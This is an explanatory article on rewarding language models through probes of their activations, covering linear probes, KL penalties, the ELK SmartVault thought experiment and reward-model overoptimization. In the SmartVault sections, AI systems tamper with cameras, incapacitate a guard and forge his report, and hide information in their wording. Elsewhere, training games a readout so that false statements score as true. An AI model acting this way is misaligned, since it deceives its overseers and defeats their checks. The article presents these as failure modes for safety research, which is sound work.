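# Using an AI's internal representation as a reward signal, and why this tends to distort it

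## Representations, probes and rewards

A large language model, which is a type of neural network, computes millions of intermediate numbers as it turns input text into output text. Researchers can often tell from these numbers that the model is handling an abusive message or a false statement, even when the output gives no sign of it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, want to use this information in training. They would measure whether the model internally represents its own answer as true, and reward the model when the measurement is high. Others expect such training to make the measurement unreliable. Understanding this dispute requires some knowledge of two techniques, reading a concept out of a network and training a network by reward.

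### Activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, whose activation vectors have between 1,152 and 5,376 entries. Activations vary with the input, but the network's weights, the numbers used to compute each layer's activations from the previous layer's, change only during training.

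The claim that a model "represents" a concept can be weak or strong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word into three levels. On the weakest, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. On the middle level, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that later processing could use. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but not in such a format, because the brain must process them much further before a simple formula could extract it. On the strongest level, the system must use the state, meaning that the state affects what the system does next. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) defines representation in the strong sense: a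 part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is present and if removing it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

Philosophers disagree about whether a definition should also require that a representation can be wrong. Harding proposed this requirement for language models in 2023, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. The idea of a model's belief does require the possibility of error, whether or not the definition of representation does. Baker and colleagues point out that a representation in the heart-rate sense cannot be mistaken, because a bare correlation provides no standard for error. A belief that a claim is true is a state that carries information about the claim, affects the model's behaviour, and can be false.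 Calling this state a belief implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces linear probes to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio. By 2021, probes were so common in language research that Belinkov reviewed their shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. Google also runs probes on the activations of its commercial Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, because a probe takes far less compute than a second language model that reads every request.

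The linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, adds the results and an offset b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that examples with the concept score near 1 and examples without it score near 0. Suppose a model's activation vector had only two entries, and was (2, 1) on a true statement and (0, 1) on a false one. Training starts at w = (0, 0) and b = 0, where both statements score σ(0) = 0.5. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a step of size 1 adds (label − score) × h to w for each example, so w becomes 0.5 × (2, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0). The true statement now scores σ(2) = 0.88 and the false one still scores 0.5. The second entry was the same for both statements, so its weight is still zero after the first step. Later steps push that weight and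 b below zero, because the false statement still scores too high. Say the researcher stops at w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and tries the probe on four new statements.

| New statement | h | w·h + b | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | (2, 0) | 3 | 0.95 |
| True | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| False | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| False | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

The standard measure of a probe's quality is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one here, and the probe orders three of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, the true statement scores 0.62 and the false one 0.73. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would not change it, though the first statement's new score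 of 0.48 would be a poor estimate of the chance that it is true. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire use probe scores to train a model. They select their probes mainly by AUC but also check calibration, which is whether about 70 percent of the cases with a score of 0.7 are positive, and plot the scores across sample texts to look for inconsistencies. Because an AUC is an average over the cases tested, a probe with an AUC of 0.99 can still give a few false statements very high scores.

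Real probes differ from the toy mainly in size. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small Gemma model reply to abusive comments, averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, and fitted a logistic regression (the formula above) to 500 replies. They fitted a probe at each of several layers and kept the one with the best AUC. The labels came from a separate text classifier that rated each reply for toxicity, so strictly speaking, the probe learned to predict that classifier's output.

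### Predicting a concept and using it

A probe with a high AUC shows that information about the concept is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a small network that takes three numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. On the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but overwriting that unit with 50 would leave the output at 9.

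Something similar happens in language models. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) decomposed the computation of the model Gemma-2-2B into many small components. They traced which components raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the model's next token. Switching off the components that raised only the probe's score cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 (these are raw sums, not squeezed into a fixed range) and never changed the next token. Switching off the components that raised only the token's probability changed the next token every time but hardly moved the score.

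Some of this separation is due to the method, since the experimenters had already sorted the components by target, and a single token is a narrow measure of behaviour. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, which matters more to anyone who wants to reward true belief. Removing the probe-only components lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. Most of the score depended on components common to both groups. Gemma's encoding of truth therefore seems more closely tied to what it writes than its encoding of toxicity is. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the probe-only components did not change the truthfulness score.

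A probe can also detect something that only accompanies the concept. Kumar fitted probes to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, and produced the deceptive ones by instructing the model to lie. The AUC was at least 0.998 at every model size. But in 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, the model had disobeyed and answered correctly. The probe distinguished these from honest answers just as well as it did the real lies (an AUC of 0.999 against 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model). Its score therefore tracked the instruction to lie, and it may have detected an intention to deceive or only a type of prompt. Kumar leaves both possibilities open.

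The same probes did badly on examples unlike their training data. In the largest model, a probe that was perfect on the kind of example it was trained on had an AUC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's separately estimated belief, so it mostly ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. When the model answered in slang or in the style of a pirate, the largest model's probe did no better than chance. Kumar fixed this second problem by adding four styles to the training examples, after which the probe scored about 0.98 on four styles that were not in its training data. This is one preprint by one author, but it agrees with what Kramár and colleagues found at Google, where probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones and more varied training data was part of the fix.

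*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two ways to test what a probe has found. In a control task, the researcher assigns random labels to words. A probe that learns these as easily as the real labels may have memorised words rather than found a concept. In the other test, the researcher deletes the direction that the probe reads from the activations and measures how much the model's performance changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises that, without evidence of this second kind, a successful probe should count only as a source of hypotheses about what the network uses. That advice may be too strict for a monitor, because a reliable correlate is good enough to raise an alarm. A reward requires more than that, because training changes the system in which the correlation held.

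### Rewards, policies and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature. At first it chooses at random, and learning makes the choices that led to reward more frequent.

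With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, and a whole answer usually counts as one action. The policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers. The reward is a single number per answer. When nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers commonly get this number from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better. A readout reward instead comes wholly or partly from activations, through a readout, which is a probe or any other procedure that turns activations into a score for a concept.

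A policy in training may come to exploit errors in whatever supplies its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why developers normally add a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), a cost on how far the policy moves from a reference model, which is often the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

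where KL is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer minus the logarithm of the reference model's. The developer sets β. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the first earns a reward of 1 and the second 0. Without a penalty the best policy always gives the first answer. With β = 1 the best policy gives it 73 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.99 percent. A weak penalty therefore does little against a reward that is consistently wrong about an answer.

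A KL penalty compares output probabilities. Two networks can assign every answer the same probability and still differ in their activations, so the penalty restrains changes in a model's representations only indirectly.

### Selecting outputs and updating weights

A developer can also use a reward without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the resulting KL distance from the original model. This is about 2.5 for 32 answers and 5.9 for a thousand, so the compute needed grows much faster than the distance. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), the formula slightly overstates the distance for language models. The paper also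 proposes training a model to imitate the selected answers, so that it needs to write only one answer per prompt.

The difference between selection and training matters for anything that reads activations, because only training changes the network. Under best-of-n, the probe still reads the network it was fitted on, and the worst a faulty probe can do is pick an answer it overrates from those the model would have written anyway. Proximal policy optimization, for years the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in this work, changes the weights in many small steps. Activations depend on weights, so after enough steps the probe may be reading activations that no longer look like those it was fitted on. Many methods combine selection and training. Wehner and Fritz had their model write five replies to each comment, used the probe to find the least and most toxic, and trained the model to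 prefer the least toxic.

### From a fact to a reward

Rewarding a model by its internal states depends on a chain from a fact, to the model's belief about the fact, to a readout of that belief, to the reward. In the SmartVault, a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond, the fact is that the diamond is still in the vault. The belief is whatever pattern of activations encodes this inside the model. The readout might be a probe's score of 0.93, and the reward is the number the training algorithm receives.

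The first link fails if the labels used to fit the probe pick out the wrong fact. Prasad and colleagues took their labels from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web, so the probe was fitted to treat any falsehood Gemini accepted as true. The trained model's belief can also be mistaken. If it wrongly believes the diamond is safe, even a flawless probe will give it a high score. The readout failed in Kumar's probes, which gave the same result for a lie as for a correct answer given under instructions to lie. The reward can also differ from the readout. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by ratings of how legible and relevant the answer is, so a true but clumsy correction can receive a lower reward than a smooth one that the probe slightly overrates. The training algorithm receives only the final reward, which would rise if the model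 had learned to give more true answers, but also if the probe's scores had stopped tracking the truth.

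## The plan: ask what the model knows, then reward the answer

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this plan into a research problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out but that its overseers cannot check. Researchers call this problem ELK. A solution would let developers reward an AI for outcomes that are good, not just for outcomes that look good to a human judge.

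### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, which in the right combination can stop even a very clever thief. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

The main part of this AI is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions, and outputs the video it expects the camera to record if the SmartVault carries them out. People rate how good the outcome looks in some of these videos, and the developers train another model to imitate their ratings. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor, and the SmartVault carries out the one whose video is rated highest. Nobody has to understand the plan, as long as people can recognise a good result when they see it.

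The camera can be fooled. A long sequence of actions that people can't understand might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens, and the video would get the same rating as a real success. More cameras would help, since a plan would have to fool all of them, and the owner could also send a guard to look. But a capable enough AI could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. Christiano and colleagues also dislike any arrangement where people must keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

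Christiano and colleagues start from the observation that the predictor seems to have the missing information already. Suppose a thief will put a picture in front of the lens and take the diamond. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to account for the picture somewhere in its computation. They have no formal definition of when a model "knows" such a fact, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the computation correlates reliably with the fact, and the model predicts well because of this correlation. This is close to the strongest of the three senses of "representation" that Baker and colleagues distinguish, which requires the system to use the state.

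To get at this knowledge, the developers add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It shares the part of the network that infers what is happening, but it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" instead of producing video. A reporter is therefore a readout, and a linear probe for "the diamond is there" would be about the simplest one possible. If the reporter answers "no", the evaluators can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works.

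### Two reporters that fit the same data

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. The obvious approach is to use only cases that people can judge with confidence. For example, developers might have a weak AI operate the vault, since its attempts at tampering would be easy to spot. They would then hope that a reporter trained on easy cases also answers honestly in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues show how this could fail by making a simplifying assumption that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor observes some of the variables and uses the net to compute how likely the possible values of the others are. Its net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The people who write the labels think with a different net, in which one variable is the diamond's location, with values like "inside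 the vault" and "in the thief's bag".

One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. It finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude. The table gives their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" for four plans.

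| Plan | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the doors before the thief arrives | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the doors open, and the thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Hold up a photograph with its edges showing while the thief takes the diamond | Photograph of a diamond | No | No |
| Play a flawless recording into the camera while the thief takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

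Only the first three plans could appear in the training data, because nobody could label the fourth correctly from the video. The reporters give the same answers on those three, so they have the same loss. But if a labeller marks a stolen diamond as safe even once, the human simulator reproduces the error and ends up with the lower loss.

Suppose the search chooses plans by the reporter's answers, locking the doors works 90 percent of the time, and the recording fools people 99 percent of the time. The direct translator gives locking the doors a 0.9 chance of "yes" and the recording a chance near zero. The human simulator gives them 0.9 and 0.99, so the search picks the recording. With this reporter, the developers still have their original problem, because the SmartVault does best by tampering with the camera.

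The same ambiguity exists in ordinary probes, such as the one Prasad and colleagues fitted to Gemini's verdicts. A linear probe is far too simple to reproduce a person's reasoning, or Gemini's, but a network that predicts human behaviour well has its own model of what people believe, and a probe could read that instead. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model in this way if developers train the two together. They note that even a single neuron that seems to represent the diamond might represent a human's belief that the diamond is there.

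### Attempts to tell them apart

Most of the ELK report is a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a case in which that method would produce something like the human simulator. The case only has to be possible. A proposal that loses this game could still work on real networks, so the defeats below show only that these proposals aren't guaranteed to work.

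The builder could try to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label the result correctly because they know what trick they planned. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful human, one who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter passes the test but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows. The builder can use AI assistants to teach people more physics, but training a network to have some knowledge may take far less effort than explaining that knowledge to a person. Christiano and colleagues compare the effort needed to train a future AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with the effort needed to train one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

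The builder can also penalise a reporter for how it computes its answers. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, so a penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator. This works when the predictor is small. As the predictor gets larger, its concepts may move further from ours and require a larger dictionary, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The human simulator may eventually become the simpler of the two.

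Another penalty discourages the reporter from relying on variables the predictor computes late. The predictor works out the video last, so an honest reporter could answer from earlier variables. This can fail if a thief first fixes the camera so that it will always show a diamond, then decides whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is fixed, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early would say "yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe.

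Developers might also detect the human simulator from statistical patterns in its answers. Suppose that repeatedly reading one memory location often corrupts the camera. The predictor has learned this, so when the plan includes these reads, it gives tampering a probability of 49 percent and a successful defence of the diamond 1 percent. A human who sees nothing odd about the memory would give each about 1 percent. The diamond looks safe in roughly half of the predicted videos, and the human simulator has to explain these using the human's beliefs, under which tampering and a successful defence are equally good explanations. It therefore reports each about 25 percent of the time but both together less than 1 percent of the time, whereas they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases if they were independent. The direct translator's answers have no such gap, so developers could penalise reporters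 that show it. A more elaborate bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, perhaps with little extra computation, but Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument for this is far from watertight.

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals, gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won if it survived the counterexamples ARC had listed by then, even if it did not solve the problem. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90 percent of the entries.

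Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. A more popular idea was to reward answers that help a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's activations, but the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Proposals that prevented this won prizes, though the reporter might still encode information in its answers to questions that the video leaves open, including whether there was any tampering.

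Another prize-winning idea is to penalize sudden changes in the answers. Consider a series of thefts in which the thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the movement fits between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change from one theft to the next, but the human simulator's answer flips once the screen moves too fast to see, so the penalty should catch it. This assumes that similar situations have similar activations. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, inserting a "not" changes the activations only slightly but greatly changes the situation they describe, so the direct translator's answers change suddenly too.

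ARC found that most entrants proposed approaches it had already considered. That may mean there are few simple ideas left to find, or that the entrants had all read the same report. When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

### From narrow answers to a utility function

Even a perfect reporter would answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. It includes asking whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, but not whether it is still the same diamond after somebody has replaced its atoms one by one over many years, or how good the consequences of a plan are.

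An appendix argues that narrow answers may nevertheless be enough to define an acceptable utility function, a score for outcomes that even a very capable AI could safely maximise. The construction relies on delegation:

1. The AI considers many actions, each leading to a different future. The user asks narrow questions about the next day or so in each one, such as whether they have eaten, whether anyone has hurt them, and whether the person on camera is really them.
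2. From all these futures the user picks the person they would most trust to decide next. This will usually be their own self of tomorrow, in one of the futures where the day went well.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, using the same kind of questions, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI scores each of its present actions by how much the last person in the chain would approve of it.

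This scheme doesn't require anyone to ask the AI what is good. The AI also doesn't have to predict what people in the distant future will want, as long as it keeps them safe and saves resources for them to use once they have decided. The scheme does assume that keeping people safe is fairly easy for an AI that is also pursuing complicated plans, and that its predictions of human choices are good enough.

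It also has a known gap. Suppose someone picks an advertisement so cleverly that a person who sees it will, five years later, devote their life to making paperclips. Every day until then looks normal, so narrow questions would reveal nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues propose comparing this future with those in which the person saw a different advertisement, since in nearly all of them the person would think making paperclips was a bad idea. But the AI would then have to answer questions about things that never happen, and they think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. They offer the utility function as an illustration, and it is better evidence that honest answers to simple questions would be very valuable than that they would be enough. Each person in the chain also uses the reporter's answers to choose among futures, so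 one wrong answer can determine who makes all the later choices.

### Pointing a model's own search at a concept

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) makes a related proposal that uses neither a reporter nor a reward. It assumes that a trained model has an internal concept for something developers would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the model contains a general-purpose search, a part that can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. With good enough tools for looking inside the model, developers could find both and set the concept as the search's goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

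If the plan worked, developers would set the model's goal by hand, so they would no longer have to worry that training had given it a different goal from the one they intended. They would still have to choose the goal well. Wentworth thinks the method is too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. As in the SmartVault example, a developer who looks for the concept "the diamond is safe" may instead find "the owner believes the diamond is safe", and a search aimed at the second concept would look for ways to deceive the owner.

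Critics in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly attack the assumption about search. One argues that a model can't practically consider many plans, so most of its skill must lie in which plans it comes up with, and changing the goal would not change that skill. Another gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has specialised rules for judging whether a move helps to win. Making it keep as many pawns as possible instead would mean replacing those rules. Wentworth replies that general methods can produce such rules for new goals. For instance, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide for any start and any exit. He adds that people take on new goals all the time, like a colleague of his whose tasks have included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping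 books abroad and settling neighbours' complaints. The first critic came to accept that a model could be built this way but still expected real ones to depend more on specialised skills, and neither side had experiments to settle the question.

### Scoring plans and training the model that is read

Developers who had an honest reporter could use its answers to guide a search over predicted futures, as in the SmartVault, or use them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues mention both uses in a footnote. When the answers are the reward, the model being trained may also be the one whose activations supply it.

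Let a be a plan, θ the weights of a model, h(a, θ) the model's activations when it processes the plan, and R the score that the readout computes from those activations. A search over plans solves

choose a to maximise R(h(a, θ)), with θ fixed

Training a policy on readings of its own activations solves

choose θ to maximise the average of R(h(a, θ)), over plans a that the policy with weights θ produces

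In the first problem, as in best-of-n sampling, only the plan can change. In the second, θ determines both which plans the policy produces and how it encodes them, so training can raise the score by changing either one.

The toy probe from the previous section gave a score of 0.27 to a false statement with activations (0.5, 1). A search for a higher score would have to pick a different statement. Training could instead shift the activations for the same statement to (2, 0), which were previously those of a true statement. The score would then rise to 0.95, even though the statement would still be false.

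In practice the two uses can overlap. Developers may have to retrain the predictor on plans the search finds so that it can predict the results of sophisticated plans. This also changes the predictor's activations, even though the training rewards accurate predictions rather than high scores. Christiano and colleagues add that a realistic system would probably replace brute-force search with a learned policy, and that they would then want to elicit that policy's knowledge too. A developer can also train a policy on scores read from a separate, frozen model. The policy's own activations may then change without affecting those the readout uses. Retargeting raises the same issue because Wentworth expects to repeat it during training, and the concept the search points to may change in the meantime.

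One of the proposals in the ELK report suggests that a reward that keeps changing the predictor would break the honest reporter, the direct translator, before the human simulator. The direct translator depends on details of the predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th variable equals the 187th, and many small changes to the predictor would turn its answers into nonsense. The human simulator needs only the actions and the predicted video, so it keeps working as long as the predictor represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use this difference to identify the honest reporter, by penalising reporters that work with many different predictors.

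## Why optimization finds the readout's errors

The human simulator is a bad readout that passes every test its developers can run. A much better readout, one that is right about nearly every plan, can still fail when a developer optimizes for its score. The argument for this applies to any score that stands in for what a developer wants, and it has four premises:

1. The readout is imperfect, so it gives some bad outputs a good score.
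2. Some of these bad outputs score higher than every good one.
3. The search or the training algorithm can reach them.
4. It reaches them more often the more it optimizes.

Nobody claims to have a perfect readout, but a readout's mistakes could all fall among middling scores, below its best honest successes. Linear probes give one reason to expect errors at the top. A linear score keeps rising in one direction, so the highest scores go to activations further out than any the researcher labelled. For example, the toy probe gave a true statement with activations (2, 0) a score of 0.95. It would give a statement with activations (5, 0) a score of 0.9999, although nothing in the training data looked like it and the researcher has no idea whether it is true.

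Errors at the top can also come from the labels, as with the human simulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes.

### A rare plan with a very high score

Suppose 10 percent of the plans a model writes are bad. The readout scores almost all the bad plans below every good plan, but one plan in 10,000 is bad and outscores every good plan. The readout still looks excellent on a standard test, with an AUC of 0.999.

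If the developer now uses best-of-n sampling, the chosen plan will be overrated whenever any of the n sampled plans is, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

| Plans sampled | Chance that the chosen plan is bad |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The first two rows include samples in which every plan was bad. Selection helps a great deal at first and works best with four plans. Beyond about 1,050 plans, choosing by the readout is worse than choosing at random. The readout's accuracy on ordinary plans is the same in every row.

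Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a test covers only a small sample of plans. If one plan in 10,000 is overrated, a developer who checks 1,000 random plans has only a 9.5 percent chance of including one, and will probably conclude that the readout is fine. A search through 100,000 plans will then almost certainly pick an overrated one. If only one plan in a billion were overrated, the same search would pick one just 0.01 percent of the time.

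### When selection still helps

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage doesn't cover how much of the measure's value survives, which depends on how the errors are distributed.

In the mildest case, the score s is the sum of the truth and an error, and these are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Here "truth" means how good the output really is, as a number. If σ_T and σ_E are the standard deviations of the truth and the error, then

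E[truth | score s] = s · σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this and interprets it to mean that some of the selection effort goes into finding better outputs and the rest into finding larger errors, in proportion to the variances of the true value and the error. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. Selecting with a perfect readout would give an average true value of about 3.2. The developer is still better off than without the readout, and a larger sample would help further.

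This reassuring result depends on the shape of the error's distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as large gains and losses on the stock market do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, is independent of the true value, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. If both were normally distributed, an output with a very high score would usually have a fairly high true value and a fairly large error. With the heavy-tailed error, it usually has an enormous error and an ordinary true value. As the developer demands higher and higher scores, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to that of unselected ones.

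A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the chance that an output of the reference model scores above x is 1/x³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time has an average score at least 10 points higher than the reference model's, at a KL distance of only 0.15, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10 sampling. With outputs that score above a million, the same gain requires only one in 100,000, and the KL distance falls to about 0.0003. Higher scores can make the KL distance as small as one likes, so no choice of penalty rules out such policies. The proof does not show whether training would find one.

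Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They had a Llama model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were close to a normal distribution. They then searched for strings of tokens with high scores. A policy that used the best string they found 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL distance of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. They found no sign of a heavy tail, though they could search only a tiny part of the possible strings.

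A probe score between 0 and 1 can't be heavy-tailed, but a developer who rewards the raw sum w·h + b loses this guarantee. Bounding the score doesn't prevent errors like the overrated plans in the table above, which could score 0.99 when the best good plan scores 0.94.

Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on the truth. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the truth has a standard normal distribution, and the readout is exactly right about every output with a truth above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The readout is unbiased, since its average error is zero at every level of truth. But an excellent output can only score 6 if its truth is 6, which happens about once in a billion outputs, while a mediocre one just needs a lucky error. Among outputs that score 6 or more, mediocre ones outnumber excellent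 ones by more than a million to one. However high a score the developer demands, the average truth levels off. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It is in fact 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre outputs.)

### Overoptimization of reward models

To test whether real models behave like this, a researcher needs to know how good every output really is. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Then they optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO).

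The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the score that the developers were optimizing went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, the gold reward was close to

d × (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d × (a − b·log d) for PPO

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that value, which means four times the KL distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked that it still held at n = 60,000.

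Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors more selection always improves true quality. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed, so they similarly suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to be worse.

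This effect was smaller for larger reward models and for those trained on more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL distance, which is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable policy must exploit a given readout sooner. However, Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and thought both were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

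*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The PPO formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

A newer result describes how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a policy with a KL budget K and a reward model fitted to M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

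√(min(log M, K))

A larger KL budget helps only until it reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, because beyond that point the data contain no further information about which outputs are best. To test how the gain depends on M, they repeated the gold-reward experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold reward achieved. A curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain, but a straight line in M explained only 57 percent. Under the √(log M) rule, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent.

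The proof also shows that too much optimization would be harmless if the score equaled the expected truth of each output given the comparisons. The average truth of the policy's outputs would then equal their average score, so extra optimization might stop helping but would never do damage. This condition is much stricter than the calibration that Prasad and colleagues checked, which only has to hold on average over many cases. The readout in the table could be almost perfectly calibrated on average, because its large errors affect only one plan in 10,000.

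These experiments used reward models that score text. The statistics involve only a score and the true value it is meant to measure, so they also apply to a search that scores plans with a fixed probe. When training also changes the activations, the score can diverge from the true value in ways that none of these formulas describe.

### Yudkowsky's argument about detectors

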